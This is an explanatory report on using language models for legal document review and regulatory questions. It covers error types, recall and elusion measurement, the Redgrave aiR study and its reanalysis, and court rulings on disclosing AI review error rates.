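# Language models in legal discovery and regulatory interpretation: accuracy, human review and liability

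## What the models are used for, how they err and which duties apply

Large language models are computer programs, trained on enormous amounts of text, that write replies to whatever text a user gives them. Law firms, companies and government agencies now use them to search large collections of documents or long bodies of rules for the few passages that decide a legal question. Other people depend on the results, since a party to a lawsuit has to trust its opponent to hand over documents that damage the opponent's own case. A company that misreads a regulation can also break the law for months before anybody notices.

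### Three uses

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute. A document that falls within the other side's written requests is *responsive*, and the party holding it must produce it unless it is *privileged*, meaning that it is a confidential lawyer-client or trial-preparation document. Sorting the documents accounted for about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents in a 2012 survey by the research institute RAND, cited in *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (Aron Ahmadia and four co-authors, Journal of Technology Law & Policy, 2026). LinkedIn, which three people sued in 2022 over an alleged monopoly in professional social networking, decided to give most of this work to a language model. The model would make the final decision on whether each of 204,444 documents was responsive, and people would check samples,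 according to *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026) in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery.

Companies also use models to check contracts against a list of requirements. Article 28 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, lists terms that must appear in a contract with any supplier that handles personal data on a company's behalf. Among other things, these terms require the supplier to delete or return the data when the service ends and to allow audits. A company with several hundred suppliers can give a model each contract and the list, and ask for a yes or no on every term plus the clause that supports the answer. Companies can use the same method to check their conduct, by giving the model a description of what they do, such as a planned advertisement or a record of trades, instead of a contract.

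The remaining use starts with a question. A warehouse manager in the United States whose employee has gone to hospital after a fall may ask a chatbot how soon the company must tell the authorities. Federal workplace-safety rules require a report within 24 hours of an in-patient hospitalization and within eight hours of a death. They do not count a stay for observation or tests alone. California, which runs its own safety program, normally allows no more than eight hours to report a serious injury. A useful answer has to combine these provisions, which are in different paragraphs and different codes.

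### From text to verdict, and where errors enter

LinkedIn's tool, aiR for Review, comes from the software company Relativity, whose documentation shows the usual sequence for discovery. Software extracts the plain text from every file. The legal team writes instructions that describe what counts as responsive, or, in Relativity's tool, can have them drafted from the requests for production. The model receives the instructions and a document's text, and returns a prediction and a score. For a document rated as relevant, aiR for Review also provides a written justification, a counterargument and citations to the text. The team compares these results with its own decisions on a small set of documents and rewords the instructions where the two differ. Relativity's *Running aiR for Review* recommends a test on 50 documents before any larger run.

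Contracts and regulations often need one more step, because the whole text may be too long to send to the model. Software splits the text into short passages, then converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It sends the model only the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the model writes its answer from them.

Relevant text can be lost before the model receives anything. LinkedIn narrowed its collection with 25 search strings, so any relevant email that contained none of them never reached the tool. Pictures and spreadsheets with heavy formulas lose much of their content when software converts them to plain text, and Relativity advises against using the tool on them. In one project that Relativity describes, 197,010 documents went to the model and 4,932 were set aside for other inspection. Relativity also warns that the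 model cannot match a person's decision to mark an email as relevant because of its attachment, since the model works only from the text of the email itself.

Long documents can also cause problems. According to Relativity, the tool returns an error and no result if a document and the instructions together exceed the size limit, so the team at least knows which documents to read by hand. A system that trims an overlong contract and processes the rest gives no such warning. Retrieval can also fail without warning. The warehouse manager's question will probably retrieve the federal paragraph with the 24-hour limit, because the wording is so close, but may well miss the Californian one.

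Errors can also come from the instructions. Relativity's guidance lists unclear wording, undefined acronyms and code words as sources of error. A human reviewer who does not know whether "pricing documents" includes a customer's complaint about a discount can ask a colleague, while a model applies one reading of the phrase and continues. William Hamilton, writing in the same issue of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, counts it as an advantage that software, unlike human teams, applies a review protocol identically to every document, but software also applies a badly worded protocol identically to every document.

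Finally, when the retrieved passages do not contain the answer, a model may still generate one from patterns it learned in training. The answer can include a quotation in convincing legal prose and the number of a section that may never have existed.

### Missed and invented passages

An *invented passage* is a clause, quotation, rule or authority that the model reports but that does not exist. A *missed passage* is a document, clause or rule that matters but that the model did not report. The two errors need different checks. Anyone can expose an invented passage by looking it up, for example by turning to clause 14.3 and finding that the contract stops at clause 12. A missed passage leaves nothing in the output to look up, so someone has to reread the source material, in full or in part, which is the work the company bought the tool to save.

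How easy it is to notice that a model has missed something depends on the task. If a contract must contain a deletion clause and the model overlooks it, the output wrongly reports the clause as missing, and the employee who receives it knows what to look for. But if the task is to flag forbidden terms, an overlooked clause produces the same report as a contract with nothing wrong in it. Discovery is closer to the second case, since a responsive email that the model discards lies among thousands that it discarded correctly.

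The reasons and citations a model gives are of limited help in checking its answers. A reader can use a citation to confirm that a passage exists and, with more effort, that it supports the conclusion, but not to rule out other passages that contradict it. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work at Relativity, caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer and may lead reviewers to trust the model too much. They treat explanations as an aid to quality control, not a substitute for sampling.

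### Measuring what a review missed

Nobody has a list of the responsive documents that a model missed, so lawyers estimate their number using four ratios from information retrieval. For example, a collection has ten documents, of which four are responsive. The model marks five documents as responsive, and three of those are. The five it discards therefore include one that the party should have handed over.

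| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | responsive documents found ÷ all responsive documents | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Precision | responsive documents found ÷ all documents marked responsive | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| Elusion | responsive documents discarded ÷ all documents discarded | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Richness | all responsive documents ÷ all documents | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |

Low recall hurts the party that requested the documents, while low precision mostly costs the producing party money. Richness is a property of the collection and doesn't measure how well the review went, but it strongly affects what the other numbers mean.

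The commonest mistake is to read low elusion as high recall. Elusion is a share of the discard pile, which may be huge, while recall is a share of the responsive documents, which may be few. The two are linked as follows:

recall = 1 − (elusion × number discarded) ÷ (richness × number in the collection)

For the ten documents this gives 1 − (0.2 × 5) ÷ (0.4 × 10), or 75%, as before. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a review that discards 900,000 documents from a collection of a million with a richness of 10%. Even an elusion of only 5% then means that the review missed 45,000 of the 100,000 relevant documents, a recall of 55%.

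In real collections, reviewers estimate elusion from a random sample, and the uncertainty can be large. In another of their examples, 10,000 of 500,000 documents are responsive and the review discards 491,500. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discards and find ten responsive ones. The best estimate of recall is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 83%. If reviewers instead read 300 discarded documents and find no responsive ones, they can be 95% confident only that elusion is no higher than about 1%. In this collection, that could mean up to some 4,900 missed documents, nearly half of everything responsive.

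All of these figures also assume that the truly responsive documents are known. In practice, a lawyer judges responsiveness by coding a sample, and lawyers disagree. Human reviewers agreed with one another only around 70 to 75% of the time in research that federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck drew on in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al.* (Peck, 2012), the first ruling to approve software for this work.

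### Who has to get it right

In American litigation, Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, printed in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, requires a lawyer (or a party without one) to sign every discovery response. The signature certifies that, to the best of the signer's knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response is consistent with the rules, serves no improper purpose and is not unreasonable given the needs of the case. If a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the signer, the client or both. Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery* describes a blatant breach in the Branhaven case, where counsel signed a response offering documents before the client had obtained access to the email servers. The court ordered client and counsel jointly to pay the other side's costs.

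The rule does not require a lawyer to find everything. The plaintiffs in Da Silva Moore argued that counsel had to certify the production as "complete". Peck replied that the word applies only to initial disclosures, the material that a party itself may use to support its case. He added that with more than three million emails, no lawyer could honestly certify completeness, whatever the search method. Discovery must instead be proportional to the needs of the case, and a party that later learns of a material gap in its response must correct it. If a party produces a privileged document by mistake and notifies the recipient, the recipient must return, sequester or destroy it. It is less settled what counts as a reasonable inquiry when no person reads most of the documents. ComplexDiscovery argues that the inquiry now consists of designing the instructions, sampling, and keeping records of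 both.

Rule 11, in *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, covers papers that a lawyer presents to the court. By presenting one, the lawyer certifies, again after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, and that its factual contentions have or will likely have evidence behind them. A law firm normally shares responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers. Rule 11 applies to a lawyer who cites an invented case in a brief, but it expressly excludes discovery, so Rule 26(g) applies to one who signs for a careless document review. The best-known case of invented citations is Mata v. Avianca (2023), where a New York court found a Rule 11 violation because the lawyer had read none of the cases cited in the filing. Judge William Matthewman, who discusses it in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, notes that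 Florida has since changed its own rules so that signing a filing certifies that the authorities cited in it exist.

Professional rules also apply to lawyers' work outside the courtroom. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, require lawyers to be competent, which includes understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and to supervise the people and outside services that help them. In 2024, the association's ethics committee applied both duties to generative AI and concluded that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

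A regulated company must comply with the law regardless of who advised it. An American employer that wrongly treats a worker as exempt from overtime owes the unpaid wages, even if it relied on advice from a lawyer, a consultant or a chatbot. If the employer acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds, it can avoid the extra damages that would otherwise double the amount it owes. Relying on a written interpretation from the Labor Department's wage and hour administrator can be a complete defense, but a private adviser's answer does not provide that defense. Whether the company can recover its loss from the adviser is a separate question.

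### How courts came to accept software in document review

Long before language models arrived, courts had to decide whether a lawyer could reasonably rely on software. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software ranks or classifies documents, traditionally after learning from human decisions. Lawyers label a training set of documents as responsive or not, and the software learns which language patterns distinguish the two groups and applies them to the rest of the collection. Training stops before the final ranking in TAR 1, while in TAR 2 the software keeps learning from every decision reviewers make.

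The main alternative was keyword search, which had a poor record. In a 1985 study that Peck recounts, David Blair and M. E. Maron gave experienced lawyers and paralegals 40,000 documents from litigation over a train accident and told them to find at least 75% of the relevant ones. The searchers believed they had done so, but their average recall was 20%.

Da Silva Moore was a sex discrimination suit against an advertising group, whose subsidiary MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted TAR in principle but disagreed about the terms. MSL wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to fix a cutoff before anyone knew what it would exclude. The protocol he approved called for seven rounds of training and then a check of a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents, in effect an elusion test. MSL also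 agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document used in training, including those it had marked irrelevant. Peck gave five grounds for his approval: the parties' agreement, the volume of email, the weakness of the alternatives, cost and the openness of the process. The district judge upheld the orders in April 2012, as *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* (2012) reported.

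Courts quickly accepted TAR after that. In Rio Tinto v. Vale (2015), Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would permit TAR when the producing party wanted to use it, and the court in Hyles v. City of New York (2016) left the choice of method to that party.

With a language model, written instructions replace the training set that taught earlier software what to look for. Ahmadia and colleagues regard the result as technology-assisted review (TAR) with a new classification engine, which lawyers can test against human-coded samples as they did the old one. In *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, an opinion article from January 2026, lawyers at Winston & Strawn wrote that no authority had declared generative AI reasonable for deciding responsiveness, and that courts had yet to address how parties should measure and report its error rates.

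## The Redgrave experiment on document review

In June 2026 Redgrave, a law firm that specializes in electronic discovery, published a working paper in which Robert Keeling and three co-authors compared a language model with a conventional review team on the same documents. The model, run in Relativity's aiR for Review, found 88% of the responsive documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. A team of 24 people, helped by older machine-learning software, found 64% in 1,123 hours. In October, Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, used Redgrave's data to argue that the two reviews had performed different tasks, and that the methods were about equally good when applied to the same task. Much of the disagreement is about whether a person or the software makes the final decision on a document.

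### How the comparison worked

Redgrave took 45,004 of about 1.4 million documents from the files of the drug manufacturer Mallinckrodt, held in a public archive on the opioid industry at the University of California, San Francisco. The test for responsiveness was difficult: a document had to contain evidence that somebody had complied with, broken or recklessly ignored the federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Keeling stresses in *Results Are In* that a mention of opioids or sales was not enough. An email congratulating a sales team on a good quarter would probably fail the test, while one about whether to report a suspicious order would probably pass.

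In the aiR review, a lawyer wrote and refined the instructions, and the model labelled every document. In the managed review, Relativity's older Active Learning product, a form of TAR 2, ranked the documents for people to code. The reviewers read 34,409 documents in that order. They later coded the other 10,595, so every document has a human label. A document counted as found by the managed review only if the software had put it forward and a reviewer had then coded it as responsive.

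A single subject-matter expert set the standard for judging both reviews. He read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing how either review had classified them, and coded 73 as responsive. In *Gen AI TAR*, a detailed analysis of the working paper for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, Cameron notes that the authors counted close calls against the AI.

Relativity sells both products in the comparison. The e-discovery company Cimplifi hosted the data and ran the managed review under Redgrave's supervision. Its reviewers did not know they were part of a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), so they had no reason to work more or less carefully than usual. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* offers the paper for download and calls the study independent but does not name a funder. Keeling summarized the results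 on Relativity's blog.

### The counts behind the percentages

The recall and precision figures in this table, with their 95% confidence intervals, come from Cormack and Grossman. The counts and elusion rates are reconstructed from the published percentages. In the expert's sample, for example, only 64 documents out of 73 give a recall of 87.7%, and only 224 flagged documents then give a precision of 28.6%.

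| In the expert's sample of 1,000 | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged as responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Responsive documents among the discards | 9 of 776 | 26 of 880 |
| Elusion | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The intervals are wide because recall depends on only 73 documents, each worth 1.4 percentage points. Even so, the two recall intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in recall. The difference in precision is less certain because those intervals overlap.

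The whole collection contains an estimated 3,300 responsive documents, based on the sample. The managed review would have missed about 1,170 of them and aiR about 400. But aiR would have flagged about 10,100 documents, including about 7,200 that were not responsive, while the managed review would have flagged about 5,400, including about 3,300 that were not.

### How a low elusion rate can hide poor recall

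Keeling gives elusion, the share of discarded documents that were responsive, as 1% for aiR and 3% for the managed review. The managed review discarded 880 documents, and the 26 responsive ones among them were 36% of all the responsive documents in the sample. A lawyer who heard only that 97% of the discards were correct might well sign off on the production.

Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose a share *p* of the discarded documents is responsive and a lawyer checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if the lawyer finds no responsive documents in the sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues call this the Rule of Three in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* and recommend it for confirming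 that elusion is below a threshold.

For a clean sample of 100, the rule gives 3%, which was also the managed review's actual elusion rate. A lawyer who checked 100 random documents from those the managed review withheld would have had about a one in twenty chance of finding no misses, even though the review had missed more than a third of the responsive material. A clean sample of 300 would have been better evidence, but it would still have been consistent with about 400 missed documents among the roughly 39,600 withheld, or 12% of everything responsive.

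Estimating recall itself takes more work. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 385 *responsive* documents in the sample, which lawyers often misread as 385 documents in total. At a richness of 7.3%, an expert would have to read about 5,300 random documents to find that many, five times as many as Redgrave's expert read.

A larger sample doesn't help, however, if it leaves out the documents that reviewers miscoded. The managed review team ran the standard quality check by sampling documents that it had set aside, and by that measure the review had caught 100% of the responsive material. Cameron explains that this could happen because when a reviewer wrongly codes a responsive document as not responsive, the document drops out of the production and becomes training data for the software, and the standard check never returns to it.

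According to the reanalysis, the software put forward 71 of the 73 documents that the expert considered responsive (97.2%), but the reviewers then rejected 24 of those 71. So only two of the 26 missed documents were in the pile that the software had ranked too low for anyone to read. A person had opened the other 24 and coded them as not responsive, so an elusion test of the unread pile could not have detected them, even if it had been large, random and properly documented.

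Cameron concludes that validation must cover people and software together. Ahmadia and colleagues likewise recommend, for most reviews, one random sample drawn from all the reviewed documents. This matters for the reasonable inquiry that a lawyer certifies under Rule 26(g), because the managed review was a long-accepted method that the team apparently used correctly, and its own quality check would have made it look nearly perfect.

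### Who has the last word

Cormack and Grossman, both at the University of Waterloo in Canada, also note that people filtered the software's selection in the managed review but not in the aiR review. They therefore recalculated both results twice, first using the reviewers' coding to filter each tool's selection, and then with no filter on either.

| Who makes the final decision | Recall of aiR | Recall of Active Learning |
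|---|---|---|
| Cimplifi's reviewers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The software | 87.7% | 97.2% |

In this comparison, aiR no longer leads in either row of the table, and Cormack and Grossman conclude that it is comparable to the older tool but not superior.

The convincing part is the effect of the reviewers. Of the 73 documents in the whole collection that the expert coded as responsive, they coded only about 48 the same way. No tool whose selections went through this team could therefore have achieved a recall above 66%. The managed review's 64.4% was close to that limit, so its low score is hardly evidence against active learning. Keeling and his co-authors accept part of this, since, by Cameron's account, they say that the 64% reflects this particular team and set-up.

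The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because it treats every document the software gave reviewers as part of the production, apparently all 34,409, or 76% of the collection. Precision would then be about 9%, so the opponent would receive about ten irrelevant documents for each responsive one. Cormack and Grossman object that Redgrave compared methods at different trade-offs between recall and precision, but this row of their own comparison does the same. They acknowledge that such a review would probably be disproportionate because of its cost.

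The stronger of their alternatives to aiR is Scalable Continuous Active Learning (S-CAL), which they introduced about ten years ago. They trained it on the reviewers' decisions for just 2,000 documents and let it classify the rest without any human filter. Over 20 runs, it substantially matched aiR on average at both of aiR's usable settings. Software first converts the documents to numbers, which takes less than an hour, and training and running S-CAL then takes eight seconds on ordinary hardware. At the managed review's pace, junior reviewers might need 50 to 65 hours to make the 2,000 decisions, which is more than the 18 hours Redgrave's lawyer spent but far less than 1,123.

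Cormack and Grossman have an obvious intellectual stake in methods they designed. Still, their result makes it hard to attribute the headline gap to an advance in technology. The older software learned from the same reviewers who had missed a third of the responsive documents, yet it agreed with the expert better than they did. Removing the human filter seems to account for most of the improvement in recall.

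A client choosing between the two services as Redgrave tested them can still rely on the original comparison. The language model would have delivered 64 of 73 responsive documents and the managed review 47, and the reason for the difference doesn't matter to the opposing party. But the 88% recall and the 18 hours hold only if nobody reads the flagged documents before the firm produces them. Keeling himself describes the additional flagged documents as "routed for potential human review". Reading 10,100 documents at the managed review's pace would take roughly 250 to 330 hours. If Cimplifi's reviewers did the reading and had the final say, recall would also fall to about 60%. On this evidence, a firm that adds an ordinary first-level human review of the results might lose the high recall.

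The same people had argued about human reviewers before. In 2020, Keeling and three co-authors published data that they said showed attorney review significantly improves a production selected by predictive coding. Grossman and Cormack alleged a "material error" in the article, and Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues denied it in *Humans Against the Machines*. In the Redgrave data, human review raised precision from about 9% to 39%, but it also removed a third of the responsive documents that the software had found.

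Cormack and Grossman thank Redgrave for supplying the data for the reanalysis and helping them understand it. Robinson (2026), in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*, reported the reanalysis on 15 October and named Jeremy Pickens as a third author. Neither Redgrave nor Relativity appears to have published a reply by early December 2026.

### How far the experts agree

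Cormack and Grossman measure disagreement between two reviewers by their overlap, also called the Jaccard index. This is the number of documents that both reviewers mark as responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them marks as responsive. An overlap of 1 means complete agreement.

The overlap between the expert and Cimplifi's reviewers was 0.322. In the sample of 1,000, this corresponds to about 48 documents that both marked as responsive, 25 that only the expert did and 76 that only the reviewers did. They still gave the same label to about 90% of the sample, because both marked most of the documents as not responsive. When a collection contains few responsive documents, the percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of whether people agree on which documents are responsive.

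An overlap of 0.322 is also fairly ordinary. In the earlier research that Cormack and Grossman cite, pairs of professional reviewers had overlaps between 0.158 and 0.350. An archivist who judged the same records at different times had overlaps between 0.602 and 0.806 with his own earlier decisions. A tool as consistent as that archivist could still appear to make many mistakes.

In the reanalysis, aiR agreed with the expert more closely than S-CAL or the human team did when it used its strict setting, which excludes documents that the tool rates as marginal. Its overlap with the expert was 0.421, compared with 0.361 for S-CAL and 0.322 for the human team. The setting that produced the headline 88% recall includes marginal documents and those that produced an error, and its overlap was 0.275, lower than both.

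Cormack and Grossman caution that the lawyer who wrote aiR's instructions may have understood the responsiveness test the same way as the expert, while the reviewers understood it differently. Because the experiment had only one lawyer writing instructions, one review team and one expert, its results cannot separate the effect of the tool's quality from the effect of a shared reading of the test. Repeating the experiment with several independent people in each role would help.

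The expert was not entirely consistent either. After his blind review, Redgrave showed him 151 documents that he had coded as not responsive but aiR had flagged, together with the tool's reasoning and citations. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. Keeling regards this as a benefit of the tool, because it helped an expert find responsive documents he had missed, and points out that the expert kept his original decision in most cases.

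Cameron reads the same episode differently. If the ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, about the same share that aiR missed when he graded it. If they were wrong, he had abandoned correct decisions because the tool's reasoning was fluent. The study can't show which is true, because no second expert checked his decisions. It also tested changes in only one direction, since nobody showed him the tool's reasons for rejecting documents he had called responsive.

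Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a similar second look, but at every conflict between the validator and the original classification, with a log of each change. Redgrave's second look could only add to the list of responsive documents that aiR had found. It did not affect the 87.7% figure, which comes from the earlier blind coding.

### Cutoffs, costs and a famous subject

The other objections concern how the result would carry over to a real case. Active learning ranks documents, so a lawyer can review them in order and stop when new responsive documents become too rare to justify the cost. aiR instead assigns each document to one of a few categories. According to Cormack and Grossman, this leaves two usable cutoffs, strict and liberal, and no principled way to choose between them. A lawyer who wanted 80% recall with as little overproduction as possible could not set the tool to that level.

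Costs are also difficult to compare. Relativity's subscription includes an allowance of AI "units", with charges for use beyond it, but the company declined to give Cormack and Grossman figures for either. Redgrave has kept its instructions to aiR confidential, so outsiders cannot rerun that part of the experiment.

The language model may have benefited from the publicity around opioid litigation. It could have learned from the extensive press coverage and commentary which practices regulators objected to. It would not have this advantage in a software contract dispute between two little-known companies. Cormack and Grossman mention the publicity as a limitation, but nobody has measured its effect.

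### An earlier study with 1,600 documents

Redgrave's lawyers had already tested the same tool on confidential material. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, describes a test on documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The company and the e-discovery vendor that helped with the study remain anonymous. The version published in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy reports 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. An earlier draft reported 89% recall.

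The researchers first excluded about 6% of the documents because they contained no text, too little text or too much. They then drew a sample of 1,600, mostly emails and attachments, and adapted the tool's instructions from the original human reviewers' protocol. They tested the instructions on two sets of 50 documents and reworded them after each test because the tool was treating certain industry terms as proof of responsiveness. Two lawyers who had led the original review then divided the 1,600 documents between them and judged 559 to be responsive.

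| aiR's label | Documents | Responsive according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |

The headline recall of 83.9% counts only the 469 documents in the first row as found. If the borderline documents are also produced, recall rises to 96.2% and precision falls by 26 points to 58.4%. The 88% recall in the Mallinckrodt study depends on including such documents, so the fair comparison is with 96.2%.

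Elusion also depends on which rows a party chooses to produce. Of the 600 documents that aiR labelled as not relevant, only 1.7% were responsive. But if a party produced only the first row, it would discard 1,046 documents, including 90 responsive ones, and elusion would be 8.6%. A low elusion figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which documents were counted as discarded.

Precision was higher than in the Mallinckrodt study mainly because responsive documents made up 35% of the sample, against 7.3% there. With borderline documents included, aiR wrongly flagged 384 of the 1,041 non-responsive documents, or 37%. In the Mallinckrodt sample it wrongly flagged only about 17%, yet precision was half as high. Keeling is therefore right that low richness lowers precision. Cormack and Grossman answer that the same effect would lower aiR's precision in the full Mallinckrodt archive,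 where they expect responsive documents to be even rarer. If richness there were 1% and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 5%. They add that older software achieved 67% to 88% precision in a 2009 evaluation where richness never exceeded 1.5%, although the documents and questions were different.

The study provides less evidence about human reviewers than its title suggests. Keeling and colleagues describe the tool as on a par with the attorney reviewers, with fewer false positives, but they do not publish the reviewers' recall and precision for responsiveness. The two lawyers who set the standard never coded the same document, so how often they would have agreed is unknown. They were told not to defer to the tool or to the original coding, which is a weaker safeguard than not seeing either. The sample was also deliberately balanced across employees, file types and issues,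 so its 35% richness may not match that of the company's files.

aiR's results were uneven when it sorted documents by issue. For an issue limited to documents from 2023, it missed no relevant documents, but only 18% of the documents it flagged belonged there, largely because it could not use the files' date metadata. For another issue, the article reports a recall of 64% and a precision of 88%, but its own counts (64 correct, 36 wrongly flagged and eight missed) give roughly the reverse. The human reviewers did not do especially well either. In 380 documents where the tool and the original coding conflicted on at least one issue, the lawyers sided wholly with the tool in 167 cases and wholly with the reviewers in 126.

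The researchers gave up on one type of document, the company's internal workpapers. The tool could not detect which boxes were ticked on a checklist, had trouble distinguishing a blank template from a completed one, and processed each cover page separately from the document it described. These problems would not have shown up in an average recall figure for emails.

Nine of the 16 documents that ended in an error were responsive, so a firm that treats such documents as irrelevant would miss them. According to one error message, the tool had generated a citation that did not appear in the document. The software caught this invented passage before a reviewer saw it. The tool was reportedly running on a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Current models may well do better on text, but they would not recover a ticked box that the text extraction had lost.

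### Privilege calls

Neither study measured how well the tool identifies privileged documents. The 1,600-document article mentions privilege review as a common use but tests only responsiveness and issues. Cameron points out that the Mallinckrodt study included no entries from a privilege log, the list of documents that a party withholds as privileged.

The results for responsiveness do not transfer easily to privilege review. Whether an email is privileged often depends on who wrote it and in what role, and the text of a message from "Dana" may not reveal whether Dana is the company's lawyer or its head of sales. Errors also have different consequences, because a privileged document that the review misses goes to the opponent, who may read it before returning it.

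The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) advises practitioners to classify the people and organizations involved, run quality checks and have humans review the results. It treats that human review as part of the supervising attorney's responsibility. Measured error rates are harder to find. On 30 November 2026 Amazon Web Services announced legal tools for its Quick workspace and said they can support privilege assessment while attorneys keep control of the decision. Robinson (2026), in *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures*, found no accuracy or error rate for privilege assessment in Amazon's announcement, or in that of Epiq, the e-discovery company that connected its products to the workspace.

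## Schulte v. LinkedIn and the Cerebras agreement on disclosing error rates

The firm behind the Redgrave experiment chose to publish its error rates. In a lawsuit, the party that runs the review holds these figures, and its opponent often wants to see them. Two magistrate judges in the Northern District of California dealt with this problem about a week apart in the summer of 2026. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, Laurel Beeler refused to make LinkedIn disclose how often its language model was wrong. In James v. Cerebras Systems, Robert Illman signed an agreement that requires any party using AI for document review to disclose its error rates and the instructions it gave the model. The outcomes differed mainly because the cases had different discovery protocols, which are the agreed or court-ordered terms on how the parties search, review and hand over electronic documents.

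### LinkedIn's plan and the three demands

The plaintiffs in Schulte subscribed to LinkedIn Premium and allege that LinkedIn's monopoly let it overcharge them. On 15 May 2026 LinkedIn gave them the 25 search strings it would run on the files of 19 custodians, the people whose documents it had agreed to search. It said it would also use Relativity's aiR for Review to filter out non-responsive documents. The plaintiffs asked for details on 23 May. LinkedIn answered that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples from each category of results. The search strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

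The plaintiffs then asked the court to forbid keyword filtering before the model's review and to make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of all 19 custodians. They also asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking aiR's results. Beeler denied all of these requests in an order she signed on 30 June.

The plaintiffs argued that the keyword strings "artificially reduce" the set of documents the model receives. Beeler replied that they had not shown that any of the 25 strings was deficient, and had raised no concern when LinkedIn disclosed them, according to the extracts in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). If they had shown that the strings were too narrow, she wrote, their concern "might be warranted". Courts had already allowed parties to filter by keyword before applying older forms of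 TAR, in In re Biomet (2013) and Livingston v. City of Chicago (2020). She ordered the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the sides could not agree on changes.

The demand to run aiR on everything failed because of the cost. Two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes of files, and all 19 together would have had several terabytes. LinkedIn would have had to pay for processing, hosting and human review of that material.

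Beeler gave two reasons for refusing to compel disclosure of the error rates. The first was that paragraph 5(a) of the discovery protocol required a party to disclose only that it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. She treated aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review", so LinkedIn had complied by naming it and had done more than the protocol required by answering questions. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) points out that the parties had negotiated the protocol in 2023 and never tried to amend it. Beeler's second reason was a general doctrine that would apply to any method of review.

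### Discovery on discovery

Lawyers call a demand to know how an opponent searched for documents "discovery on discovery." Courts dislike such demands because the answers seldom bear on who should win the case and rarely justify their cost. Under Taylor v. Google (2024), which Beeler quoted, the requesting party must show a "specific deficiency" in the production, and "mere speculation" is not enough. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, connect this requirement to the principle that a party is generally best placed to decide how to search its own data. Without such a limit, almost any production could lead to a dispute about the search behind it.

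The plaintiffs' only evidence of a deficiency was the count of 204,444 documents, and Beeler held that the number alone did not justify an inquiry. The count was weak evidence, since a small collection may mean that the search strings were too narrow or that 25 sensible strings matched few documents.

However, the best evidence of a deficiency would be an estimate of elusion, and only LinkedIn can make one, because only LinkedIn has the documents that aiR rejected. Its quality control should produce the estimate anyway, since reviewers checking a sample of rejected documents will see how many were responsive. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove a deficiency before they may see the data that would reveal it. ComplexDiscovery calls this an asymmetry and suggests other ways to find a deficiency, such as comparing the production with documents from other sources or looking for missing custodians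 and email threads.

These methods can work when, for example, a company that negotiated with LinkedIn produces an email from LinkedIn that is missing from LinkedIn's own production. The plaintiffs then have a specific deficiency to show the court. The methods are much less useful for internal messages that no outsider received. They are also better at finding large gaps than scattered omissions, and a model that misses one responsive document in eight across 19 people's files may leave no noticeable gap.

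Elusion estimates for aiR would not have settled the argument about the search strings either, because LinkedIn's samples come only from documents that had passed the keyword filter. Suppose, for illustration, that the strings catch 80% of the responsive documents and aiR then finds 88% of those, its recall in the Redgrave experiment. The whole process finds 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, of the responsive documents, but a test of aiR's results would show 88%. The keyword searches in Blair and Maron's 1985 study did far worse than 80%. Testing the strings requires sampling the documents that contain none of them.

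### What nobody contested

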